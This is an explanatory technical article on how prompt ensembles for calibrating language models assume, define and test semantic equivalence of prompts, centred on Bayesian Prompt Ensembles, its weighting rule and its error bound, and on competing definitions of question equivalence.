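# Semantic equivalence of prompts in prompt ensembles: how it is assumed, defined and tested

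## Prompt ensembles, calibration and why the prompts must mean the same

A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts that word the same task differently, together with a rule that combines the language model's outputs into a single prediction. Its main use is to improve confidence figures, which users need to judge how far to trust an answer. The usual method assumes that all the wordings mean the same thing. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues, 2024) bases a theory of the method on this assumption, but also lists the assumption as a limitation because equivalence is "challenging to ensure in practice, and even to define".

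### A language model as a classifier

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities are enough to sort texts into classes. Tonolini and colleagues split the prompt into a task instruction *a*, which stays constant, and an input *x*, which changes. For film reviews, the instruction might be "is the sentiment of the following review positive or negative?", and the input is one review. The model then computes the probability that the next word is "positive" and the probability that it is "negative".

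In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) test models that flag unsafe images. Because these models also assign probability to words other than the two labels, they keep only the scores of the two label tokens and rescale them to sum to one. The result is p(y | x, a), the probability of class *y* given the input *x* and the instruction *a*. This version requires access to the word probabilities, but not to the model's weights, and it needs no retraining.

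The instruction is part of the classifier, and rewording it moves the probabilities. An ensemble runs the same input under several instructions and averages. Suppose the review reads "Slow to start, but the last half hour is wonderful" (the review and the numbers are invented):

| Task instruction | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment of the following review positive or negative? | 0.92 | 0.08 |
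| Does this review express a positive or a negative opinion? | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Decide whether the reviewer's view of the film is positive or negative. | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| **Equal-weight ensemble** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

With N instructions the formula is

p(y | x) = (1/N) Σᵢ p(y | x, aᵢ)

All three instructions favour "positive", but with different confidence. A user who happened to pick the top instruction would have seen 92 percent, and one who picked the middle instruction would have seen 55 percent.

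### Measuring confidence

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. The classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, one sorts the predictions into equally wide bins of confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

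ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose five of ten answers to two-class questions have a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and four of those are correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. If all ten answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE falls to 0.05 for the same predictions. This happens because the underconfidence in one half offsets most of the overconfidence in the other. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this dependence on the number of bins as the problem with all binned measures.

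Two other measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(correct class), which grows without limit as the probability of the correct class goes to zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no stated probabilities have a better expected score than the true ones. Lower is better for both. The ten answers above score 0.79 on NLL (with natural logarithms) and 0.265 on Brier, which is worse than the 0.69 and 0.25 of a classifier that assigned 50 percent every time.

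Calibration also differs from discrimination, which *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as whether a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5, and the ten answers reach only 0.38. If all ten had a confidence of 0.7, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC 0.5, so the confidences would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in deciding which answers to check. Something similar happened in Weng and colleagues' experiments, where a constant prediction, set to the share of unsafe examples in the training data, had a lower average ECE than their ensemble on both benchmarks.

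Because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality ensures that the NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the individual prompts. If the review in the first table is positive, the three instructions have losses of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.25, which average 0.31, and the ensemble has a loss of 0.29. This guarantee holds for any set of prompts, including prompts with different meanings, so a gain over the average prompt is not evidence of equivalence. The guarantee is also weak if one of the prompts is bad, because that prompt raises the upper limit on the ensemble's loss.

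In practice the gains can be much larger. Weng and colleagues ran seven models on two benchmarks with 15 rewordings that kept the task and the meaning of the labels fixed. The prompt with the median NLL was overconfident in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. The 15-prompt average had a lower NLL than the best single prompt, chosen with hindsight, in 13 of the 14 combinations, and a lower ECE in 10. Three prompts were enough for 60 percent of the typical gain in NLL. But labelled data weakens the case for an ensemble. When the researchers used labels to choose one prompt and correct its scores, that prompt beat a similarly corrected average for all seven models on new examples from the same benchmark. On the other benchmark, the average did better for six of the seven.

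### Model uncertainty and randomness in the data

A probability of 0.6 can arise in two ways. The review may be so mixed that readers would disagree about it, in which case further training would not resolve the uncertainty. Statisticians call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. Or the review may be clear to anyone who knows the slang it uses, but the model never learned that slang. This is called epistemic or model uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two questions. "What is 2+3?" has a definite answer, so any uncertainty about it comes from missing knowledge. "Who is the president of this country?", asked without context, stays uncertain however much the model has learned.

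Tonolini and colleagues regard the probabilities of a single prompt as a fair estimate of data uncertainty, but not necessarily of model uncertainty, which they consider the more important of the two for safety because it bears on when to trust a prediction at all. An ensemble is meant to supply the missing part. Consider two more invented reviews, each run under three instructions:

| Review | p(positive) under each instruction | Mean | Average entropy | Disagreement |
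|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opinion, plain words | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Clear opinion, unfamiliar slang | 0.95, 0.25, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 bits | 0.28 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: for two classes it is 1 bit at fifty-fifty and 0 at certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction, 0.97 bits for both reviews, always splits exactly into two parts: the average entropy of the individual predictions, and a remainder that measures how much they disagree. In symbols,

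H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

Researchers used the formula for ensembles of separately trained neural networks before prompt ensembles existed. The reasoning, as Hou and colleagues explain it, is that networks that have learned the true distribution all give the same prediction, while those that haven't fail in different ways. A prompt ensemble instead uses one network and varies the instruction.

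There is some evidence that the substitution works. In each of the 14 combinations that Weng and colleagues tested, the tenth of inputs whose scores varied most across rewordings had more mistakes than the tenth whose scores varied least. Variation is therefore a sign of likely mistakes, but simpler measures, such as the entropy of the prediction, more often performed better for deciding which answers to withhold.

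### Why the prompts must mean the same

These methods treat disagreement between answers as a sign of uncertainty, which makes sense only if the prompts all ask the same question. If two prompts ask different questions, getting different answers is no reason to doubt either one.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose an automatic rephraser produces two versions of the question, each naming a different film. A model that has learned about both films answers each version correctly and with near certainty. The ensemble averages the two predictions and gives each name roughly fifty percent, which looks like severe model uncertainty although the model has none.

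The same thing can happen with task instructions. For an enthusiastic review of a horror film, a model might give "positive" a probability of 0.98 when asked "Is this review positive or negative?" and "yes" a probability of 0.05 when asked "Would the reviewer recommend this film to a family?", and both probabilities could be right.

Hou and colleagues turn this into a method. They generate clarifications that make an ambiguous question specific in different ways ("'This country' refers to the US", and so on for other countries), run the model on each, and apply the same entropy formula. In their ensemble, the disagreement term estimates the ambiguity of the question, which is a form of data uncertainty. In an ensemble of equivalent prompts, that term is supposed to estimate model uncertainty. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the 0.28 bits in the table could be either kind of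 uncertainty, depending on whether the prompts mean the same. Tonolini and colleagues formalise this dependence. They show that disagreement between prompts gives a lower bound on the error that better training could remove, provided that the prompts are equivalent. They define equivalence through an imagined model with no such error left.

Most faulty rephrasings will be subtler than the family film example. "Is the review positive?" and "Did the reviewer like the film?" should get the same answer for nearly every review, but different answers for a fond review of a film that the reviewer calls terrible. Such small differences probably have little effect on average accuracy. They matter most on borderline inputs, which are the ones people want a confidence figure for.

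Even when prompts are equivalent, agreement among their answers does not show that the answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that for four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer. Those samples used the same wording of the question, but a misconception ingrained in the model could survive rewording just as well.

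### Where the method came from

Early work on combining prompts aimed at accuracy, for which equivalence hardly mattered. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested which facts BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, had learned in training. A researcher would give it "Barack Obama was born in _" and check the word it filled in. Since a badly worded prompt could hide a fact that the model had learned, they collected many wordings for each relation. They mined some from Wikipedia by taking sentences that mention both items of a known pair and keeping the words that connect them. They made others by back-translation, from English into German and back.

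They ranked the prompts by accuracy on training examples, then combined them by either averaging log probabilities over the best few or learning a weight for each prompt. The smaller of two BERT models got 31.1 percent of the facts right with hand-written prompts, 34.1 percent with the best single prompt for each relation, and 39.6 percent with the best weighted ensemble.

Many of the mined prompts were not equivalent to the originals. For a person's religion, replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy on that relation by 60 points, although most members of a religion never converted to it. For ownership, "x was acquired by y" received some of the weight alongside "x is owned by y", although a founder can own a company without having acquired it. A prompt with a slightly different meaning can still elicit the right word, and selecting prompts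 by accuracy will keep it. With learned weights, mined prompts even outperformed back-translated ones, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety of the mined set.

Calibration became the aim in 2023 with *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*. It generated the prompt variations automatically, without tuning for each relation, and found that the ensemble's confidence matched its accuracy better. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, and according to the error analysis, the main difficulty was producing good variations.

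Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023), in *Strength in Numbers*, used agreement between prompts as the confidence score. They combined several human-written prompts with others generated by a language model, and tested T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 on ten multiple-choice datasets. The method gave better calibrated confidence than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes two versions of the score. One averages the log probability of the majority answer over the prompts, and the other groups the answers and measures how well the groupings agree.

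In the same year, *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, by Jiang (a different Jiang), Ruan and colleagues, introduced CAPE, which varies the prompt by paraphrasing its template or by changing the order of the answer options. CAPE needs no training, and it significantly improved the calibration of instruction-tuned models, which tend to be overconfident. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) reproduced the reordering version by averaging the probabilities from ten random orders of the options, and found it about as good as its own, quite different method. Reordering is the safest way to keep the meaning, because the question and the options stay word for word the same, though an option such as "both of the above" can change meaning when it is moved. Paraphrasing changes the template's wording, so it can also change the meaning.

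Weng and colleagues report that, in the CAPE paper, a single prompt with temperature scaling could beat the untuned ensemble on ECE, and a single prompt takes less compute to run. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number fitted on labelled examples. Tonolini and colleagues object that the two 2023 methods they build on, prompt agreement and CAPE, weight every prompt equally, so a poor prompt affects the result as much as a good one.

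## Bayesian Prompt Ensembles: equivalence defined by a model without error

Tonolini and colleagues' method, BayesPE, gives each prompt a weight learned from a small set of labelled examples instead of weighting all prompts equally. Their theory also defines semantic equivalence exactly, and their lower bound on the model's error depends on that definition.

### How BayesPE weights its prompts

BayesPE treats the choice of task instruction as an unknown and learns about it by Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution p(a) over instructions that all ask for the same thing. The user draws N instructions from the prior and runs the model with each of them on some labelled examples, the validation set. Instructions under which the correct labels got high probability then receive more weight. The prediction for a new input is

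p(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ p(y | x, aᵢ)

with weights that sum to one.

Nobody writes the prior down, so in practice it is whatever process supplies the prompts. Tonolini and colleagues assume that all the supplied prompts are equally probable at the outset. The tutorial for their code, available as a copy in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, has nine handwritten instructions for classifying appliance reviews as positive or negative. One begins "Classify the sentiment of the given Amazon review" and another "Determine the sentiment category that best corresponds to the Amazon review".

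To find the weights, BayesPE maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood of prompt i, the log of the probability given to the correct label, summed over the validation examples. Maximizing the sum of wᵢℓᵢ alone would put all the weight on the best prompt. The rest of the formula is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal, so it pulls the solution towards an ordinary ensemble.

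Tonolini and colleagues search for the maximum with a numerical optimiser, but a short calculation gives it exactly. Let vᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(ℓᵢ) over all the prompts. Then ℓᵢ = log vᵢ + log Z, and the objective becomes

log Z − Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ / vᵢ)

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of w from v, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Since log Z does not depend on the weights, the best choice is w = v:

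wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The quantity exp(ℓᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of all the correct labels under prompt i. Making the weights proportional to it is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. For example, log-likelihoods of −10, −11 and −14 give likelihoods in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to 0.02, and weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) gives the same rearrangement in general form, and *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces the result to 1975 papers by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. The formula gives the exact weights without an optimiser. Tonolini and colleagues used an optimiser limited to 100 iterations, so if it stopped before converging, the weights in their experiments differ somewhat from the exact ones.

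### From an equal vote to a single prompt

Without validation data, every ℓᵢ is zero, so the weights are equal and BayesPE is an ordinary ensemble. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate quickly. If one prompt's log-likelihood is better than another's by an average of 0.02 per example, it has 2.7 times the other's weight after 50 examples and about 22,000 times after 500. With unlimited data, the best prompt has all the weight unless there is an exact tie, so BayesPE becomes a method for choosing one prompt.

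*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes this behaviour for Bayesian averaging in general and calls it "soft model selection". Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only while it is unclear from the data which one did. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles, and each circle is a hypothesis. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but Bayes' rule shifts the weight to the circle that happens to fit slightly better, so its accuracy gets worse as the training set grows. The BayesPE objective has the same limitation because it contains only each prompt's own score and so does not reward a prompt for correcting the mistakes of the others.

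*Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) adapts BayesPE for judge models that take images as well as text. The adapted method learns separate weights for different groups of inputs. It concentrates the weights much less than BayesPE does, because its objective counts the entropy once for every validation example instead of once in total. With a single group and M examples, the best weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ / M). If the log-likelihoods of −10, −11 and −14 came from 50 examples, the weights would be 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, close to an equal vote. The new objective assumes that a new instruction is drawn for each example, whereas BayesPE assumes that one unknown instruction accounts for all the labels.

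### The definition of equivalence

Tonolini and colleagues write θ for the parameters that the network learned in training. They then imagine optimal parameters θ*, with no reducible error, and suggest thinking of this error-free model as the same model trained on infinite data. Their Equation 7 defines a set of prompts as equivalent if

p(y | x, θ*, a) = p(y | x, θ*, a′) for all a and a′ drawn from p(a)

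Two instructions are equivalent only if the error-free model gives each class the same probability under both. Picking the same class is not enough. If the right probability of "positive" for a mixed review is 0.60 under one instruction and 0.65 under another, the two instructions are not equivalent.

Equation 7 puts no condition on how the actual model answers, so that model may respond very differently to two equivalent prompts. The ensemble is meant to pick up this difference. An error-free model would have the same log-likelihood under every equivalent prompt, so its BayesPE weights would stay equal however large the validation set became. If an actual model's weights become unequal, either its errors vary with the wording or the prompts were not equivalent, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

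### Why disagreement is a lower bound on error

Take one input, and let pᵢ be the actual model's prediction under prompt i, p̄ the weighted average of these predictions, and r the error-free model's prediction. The error of prompt i is the KL divergence of pᵢ from r:

KL(pᵢ ‖ r) = Σ pᵢ(y) log(pᵢ(y) / r(y)), summed over the classes y

The logarithm splits into two parts:

log(pᵢ / r) = log(pᵢ / p̄) + log(p̄ / r)

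Now average over the classes and then over the prompts. The part with pᵢ / p̄ becomes the average divergence of the individual predictions from the ensemble's prediction. This is the same disagreement that appears in the entropy formula for ensembles. In the other part, log(p̄ / r) is the same for every prompt, so averaging the pᵢ in front of it gives p̄, and the result is KL(p̄ ‖ r). Therefore

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ r) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ r)

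or, in words,

average error = disagreement + error of the averaged prediction

The error of the averaged prediction cannot be negative, so disagreement is at most as large as the average error (Equation 6 of the paper). Tonolini and colleagues state this inequality as an average over all the networks that training could have produced, but the identity holds for each network separately, including the user's.

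Suppose that, for a two-class question, two equally weighted prompts give "positive" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the error-free answer is 0.8. With natural logarithms, the errors of the two predictions are 0.037 and 0.223, which average 0.130. The averaged prediction is 0.7, and its error is 0.028. The individual predictions diverge from it by 0.116 and 0.087, and the average of these, 0.102, is the disagreement. The identity is then 0.130 = 0.102 + 0.028. A user can calculate only the 0.102, since the other two numbers require the error-free answer.

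The identity belongs to a family that *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives for many measures of loss, each with its own rule for combining the predictions. The rule matters because BayesPE's theory and its evaluation measure error in opposite directions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the avoidable part of a model's expected NLL is KL(r ‖ p), with the true probabilities first. In that direction, the split that depends only on the predictions uses a geometric average, which averages log probabilities and rescales the result. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric average is 0.75 and the split is 0.119 = 0.112 + 0.007. Equation 6 has the model's probabilities first, so it is not directly a statement about NLL. It is also uninformative when the error-free model is certain of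 one class, because any probability that the actual model gives to another class then makes the error infinite, and every finite disagreement is below it.

Tonolini and colleagues prove the same bound for Bayesian neural networks, where the ensemble's members are networks with different parameters. The bound needs no equivalence condition there, because all the networks receive the same question and so share one correct answer r. With prompts, a common r is an assumption, which the derivation uses when it treats log(p̄ / r) as the same for every prompt.

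### When the correct answers differ

Without that assumption, each prompt has its own correct answer rᵢ, and disagreement can exceed the average error. In the table, the predictions stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and only the correct answers vary.

| Correct answers to the two prompts | Average error | Disagreement | Is the bound true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.130 | 0.102 | Yes |
| 0.82 and 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.102 | Yes |
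| 0.84 and 0.76 | 0.086 | 0.102 | No |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.102 | No |

In the bottom row, as in the *Jungle Book* example, the model has answered two different questions perfectly, but a user who trusted the bound would conclude that it must be wrong by at least 0.102 on average. Tonolini and colleagues explain the bound using two prompts that must have the same answer. If the model gives different answers to them, at least one is wrong, but in the bottom row both are right. The predictions are identical in all four rows, so the user cannot tell from the ensemble's output which row applies.

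The bound is still nearly right when prompts are nearly equivalent. Suppose the correct answer to each prompt gives each class at most exp(ε) times its probability under some common answer r. Then each prompt's error is at most ε lower than it would be if r were the correct answer to all of them, so disagreement can exceed the average error by at most ε. But ε also depends on the error-free model. It is most likely to matter when disagreement is small, because differences in meaning could then account for all of it.

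Even with equivalent prompts, the size of the disagreement depends on the weights as well as the model. If the prompt that gives 0.9 has a weight of 0.95, disagreement falls from 0.102 to 0.023 and the average error from 0.130 to 0.046. With all the weight on that prompt, disagreement is zero, but an error of 0.037 remains. A larger validation set can therefore reduce BayesPE's estimate of model uncertainty to zero by shifting the weight onto one prompt, even though the model has not changed.

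The range of wordings also affects how much the answers disagree. Two of the nine instructions in the code tutorial differ only in the position of the word "provided". They are almost certainly equivalent, but the model will probably answer both almost alike, so the pair adds little to the disagreement. More extensive rewordings could expose more of the model's errors, but they would also be more likely to change the question.

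### Checking the definition in practice

Nobody has the error-free model, and anyone who did would use it instead of the ensemble. Existing models can't replace it, because when one of them answers two prompts differently, the cause may be an error or a difference in meaning. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but its answers would have the same ambiguity. The user can't solve this by dropping the prompts that disagree with the rest. That would remove some prompts with a different meaning, but also the disagreement that was supposed to reveal the model's errors.

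Matching answers across a dataset do not establish equivalence of meaning either. Tonolini and colleagues test spam detection in YouTube comments, among other tasks. If every spam comment in a collection contained a link and no other comment did, the error-free model would give the same answers to "Is this comment spam?" and "Does this comment contain a link?" The bound is valid for those comments, because it applies to each input separately and requires only that the prompts share a correct answer. It stops being valid for a spam comment that contains a phone number instead of a link. Equation 7 does not specify which inputs it covers, so a user has to decide whether it means the validation set, all the inputs the system will receive, or every possible input. Only the last of these comes close to sameness of meaning, and no finite test can establish it.

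### Wording as evidence about the writer

It is also unclear what counts as an error for the error-free model. Language models learn to predict text, and a perfect predictor of text would not necessarily ignore the wording of a question. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that to predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of author is writing it, because authors differ in what they believe. A good predictor would continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is" with something an author who believes this might write, although the belief is false.

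In a toy experiment, Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each. Some authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas then trained a small language model on the documents without author labels. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for one type, the model's propositions matched that type's beliefs 89 percent of the time.

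Instructions could carry the same kind of information. If carefully worded questions on the web tend to get more reliable answers than careless ones, a perfect predictor of web text should give the correct class a higher probability after a careful question than after a careless one. Equation 7 would then fail for two instructions that any reader would call equivalent. More training on web text would not help, because the text itself contains the difference.

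One can avoid this by defining the error-free model as perfect at the task instead of perfect at predicting text. Equation 7 then makes sense, but "trained on infinite data" no longer describes the model unless the data are special. Tonolini and colleagues specify that the data include "all possible semantically equivalent inputs for a given output". A model trained on such data would learn to ignore the wording. But whoever assembled the data would already need to know which inputs are equivalent, so the definition becomes circular.

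Existing models respond to signs of who is writing. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations between people and chatbots before fixed questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, chosen so that the correct answers do not depend on who is asking. In some of these areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. This is indirect evidence about rewording, because the final question stayed the same and the conversations varied in content as well as style. For medicine and law, the researchers selected the questions that each model was most uncertain about. They regard the differences as bias, which is consistent with defining an error-free model as one that is perfect at the task. If an error-free model is instead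 a perfect predictor of text, some of the differences might be accurate predictions of how such conversations continue.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) looked for the source of such differences in a model's internal activations. Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, changed with the user's stated identity. But a classifier that uses the activations to tell true answers from false ones gave highly stable results across identities. The paper concludes that the identity cues affect which answer the model expresses but leave its factual knowledge intact. If rewording an instruction has the same effect, disagreement between rewordings would still be an error by Equation 6, but it would not show that the model lacks knowledge.

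### Agreement and shared errors

The bound does not help when equivalent prompts agree on a wrong answer. If both prompts give "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the correct probability is 0.2, disagreement is zero and the average error is 1.146. All of the error is in the averaged prediction, where the ensemble cannot detect it. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) states the intuition in one direction only: if similar prompts lead to vastly different predictions, the network must be uncertain.

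Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call disagreement the visible part of a model's error and the remainder the invisible part, which includes every mistake that the members share. They studied ensembles of separately trained language models and found that members disagree less when they share more of their training. According to their fitted curve, members that share the first half of their training disagree about 63 percent less than fully independent members. A prompt ensemble has only one network, so its members share all of their training. The 63 percent figure does not apply to prompt ensembles, because prompts vary the input rather than the training, but a fact missing from the training data is missing under every prompt.

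### What the authors concede

Tonolini and colleagues write that equivalence is "impossible to ensure in practice with generated prompts", because Equation 7 involves a model with no reducible error. They report that automatic rephrasings, including prompts refined with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), approximated equivalence well enough for BayesPE to be well calibrated in their experiments. They say that a better definition of equivalence, a test for it and a way of ensuring it still need to be studied. They also list as a limitation that they propose no specific method for generating suitable prompts, and that automatically generated ones may introduce biases.

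Good calibration does not show that the prompts are equivalent, partly because of how BayesPE sets its weights. A prompt that asks a different question, and so elicits wrong labels, has a low likelihood on the validation set. If its log-likelihood is 10 below that of the best prompt, its weight is at most 1/22,000, so it hardly affects the prediction. The ensemble can then be well calibrated even though one of its prompts is not equivalent to the others. A prompt that has a different meaning but still gets the validation labels right keeps its weight.

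Later papers have used the assumption without testing it. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes BayesPE as interpreting variability across equivalent prompts as model uncertainty, and builds on it. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), on code generation, uses system prompts that it calls semantically equivalent although they "differ in phrasing and emphasis". It generates one program per prompt, measures the model's average uncertainty over the words of each program, and uses the variance of these averages as a proxy for instability in what the model knows. The variance would be zero if the prompts led to different programs with equal average uncertainty, so this proxy does not measure the disagreement in Equation 6. The paper then fits a formula that predicts failure from the average and the variance, using programs already known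 to work or fail. The estimate can be useful whether or not the prompts are equivalent, but the bound does not support reading the variance as model uncertainty.

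## Why sameness of meaning is hard to define for prompts

Under Equation 7, two prompts are equivalent if a model without error would answer both alike, but nobody has such a model. Other definitions exist, but they differ on which prompts are equivalent. For example, if "positive" counts as "yes", the questions "Is this review positive or negative?" and "Would this reviewer recommend the product?" have the same answer for most product reviews. The answers differ when a reviewer praises a camera but advises readers to wait for the next version, or criticizes a kettle but recommends it because it is cheap.

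| Definition | Two prompts are equivalent if | Is this pair equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | each follows from the other | No |
| Same complete answers | they have the same complete answer in every possible situation | No |
| Same compliant outputs | exactly the same outputs comply with both, for every input | No |
| Same task | either one would serve the user's purpose | Depends on the purpose |
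| Graded similarity | their similarity score is above a threshold | Depends on the score and the threshold |
| Identical behaviour | the model in use gives the same probabilities under both | Depends on the model |

### The present model or an ideal one

Identical behaviour is the easiest definition to check, because a user only has to run both prompts and compare the probabilities. But it makes the ensemble pointless, because if every prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the average is also 0.9, and there is no disagreement that could reveal the model's errors.

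Defining equivalence by an ideal model, as Equation 7 does, avoids this problem, but then nobody can check the definition directly.

Loosening the requirement of identical behaviour does not help much. Suppose a user accepts only prompts whose predictions for a two-class question are within 0.1 of each other. The disagreement between two equally weighted prompts then can't exceed 0.036, out of a maximum of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), however wrong the model is. The selection rule itself limits the uncertainty estimate. Requiring only that the prompts lead to the same class has a similar problem, because it removes every pair of prompts on which the model's errors are large enough to change its answer.

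One can try to avoid the dilemma by defining equivalence through language instead of a model's behaviour. Someone who knows English can often tell that two questions mean the same thing without knowing the answer to either. Questions with the same meaning should have the same correct answer, and a model that is perfect at the task would satisfy Equation 7.

### Entailment between answers and between questions

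Mutual entailment is a common way to make sameness of meaning exact. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied it to answers rather than prompts, counting two answers as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. They sampled several answers to one question and used entropy to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 when all three count as different, but 0.33 when the two Paris answers count as one. They tested for entailment with a smaller language model trained to recognise it, whose results agreed with hand-made labels 92.7 percent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 percent on another.

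To apply this test to the pair, we must turn the questions into statements. "The review is positive" does not entail "The reviewer would recommend the product", as the camera review shows. The kettle review shows that the second statement does not entail the first either.

Context makes the test harder to apply to task instructions. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are approximately equivalent in many settings, but that someone who dislikes chihuahuas may well love other dogs. "Would this reviewer recommend the phone?" means the same as "Would this reviewer recommend the product?" for a review of a phone, but not for a review of a phone case. An instruction's context includes the input, which changes every time, so two instructions can be equivalent for one review and not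 for the next.

Questions are also neither true nor false, so one question cannot entail another in the ordinary sense. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, nevertheless define two questions as equivalent if each entails the other. Their formula treats entailment between questions as a yes-or-no fact without defining it, so in practice the judge model they use determines what counts as entailment. The judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

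Theories of questions offer a definition. In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that to know a question is to know what counts as an answer to it. In the 1980s Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed a theory in which a question sorts all possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also settles the second. "How many stars did the reviewer give?" entails "Did the reviewer give more than three stars?", but not the other way round. Two questions are equivalent if they sort the situations into the same groups. The pair does not:

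| Review | Positive or negative? | Would recommend? |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the camera and tells readers to buy it | Positive | Yes |
| Praises the camera but tells readers to wait for the next version | Positive | No |
| Grumbles about the kettle but recommends it at the price | Negative | Yes |
| Grumbles about the kettle and tells readers to avoid it | Negative | No |

The question about tone puts the two camera reviews in one group and the two kettle reviews in the other. The question about recommending puts one camera review and one kettle review in each group. A review's answer to one question therefore doesn't determine its answer to the other.

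An ensemble needs more than prompts that group inputs the same way. If every review is either positive or negative, "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" sort reviews into the same two groups, so the theory makes them equivalent. But for a glowing review, an accurate model might give "yes" a probability of 0.98 for the first question and 0.02 for the second, and the average of 0.50 would look like complete uncertainty. The user therefore also has to specify which class each answer to each question stands for. Even questions that look more alike can differ when a review is neutral, because the answer to "Is this review positive?" is then "no", while "Is this review positive or negative?" offers no correct answer.

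The definition is too permissive in mathematics. Moschovakis, in *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy*, objects that if a sentence's meaning depends only on whether it is true in each possible situation, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" means the same as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Questions have the same problem. "Is n even?" and "Is n² even?" have the same answer for every whole number n, but hardly anyone would say they mean the same thing.

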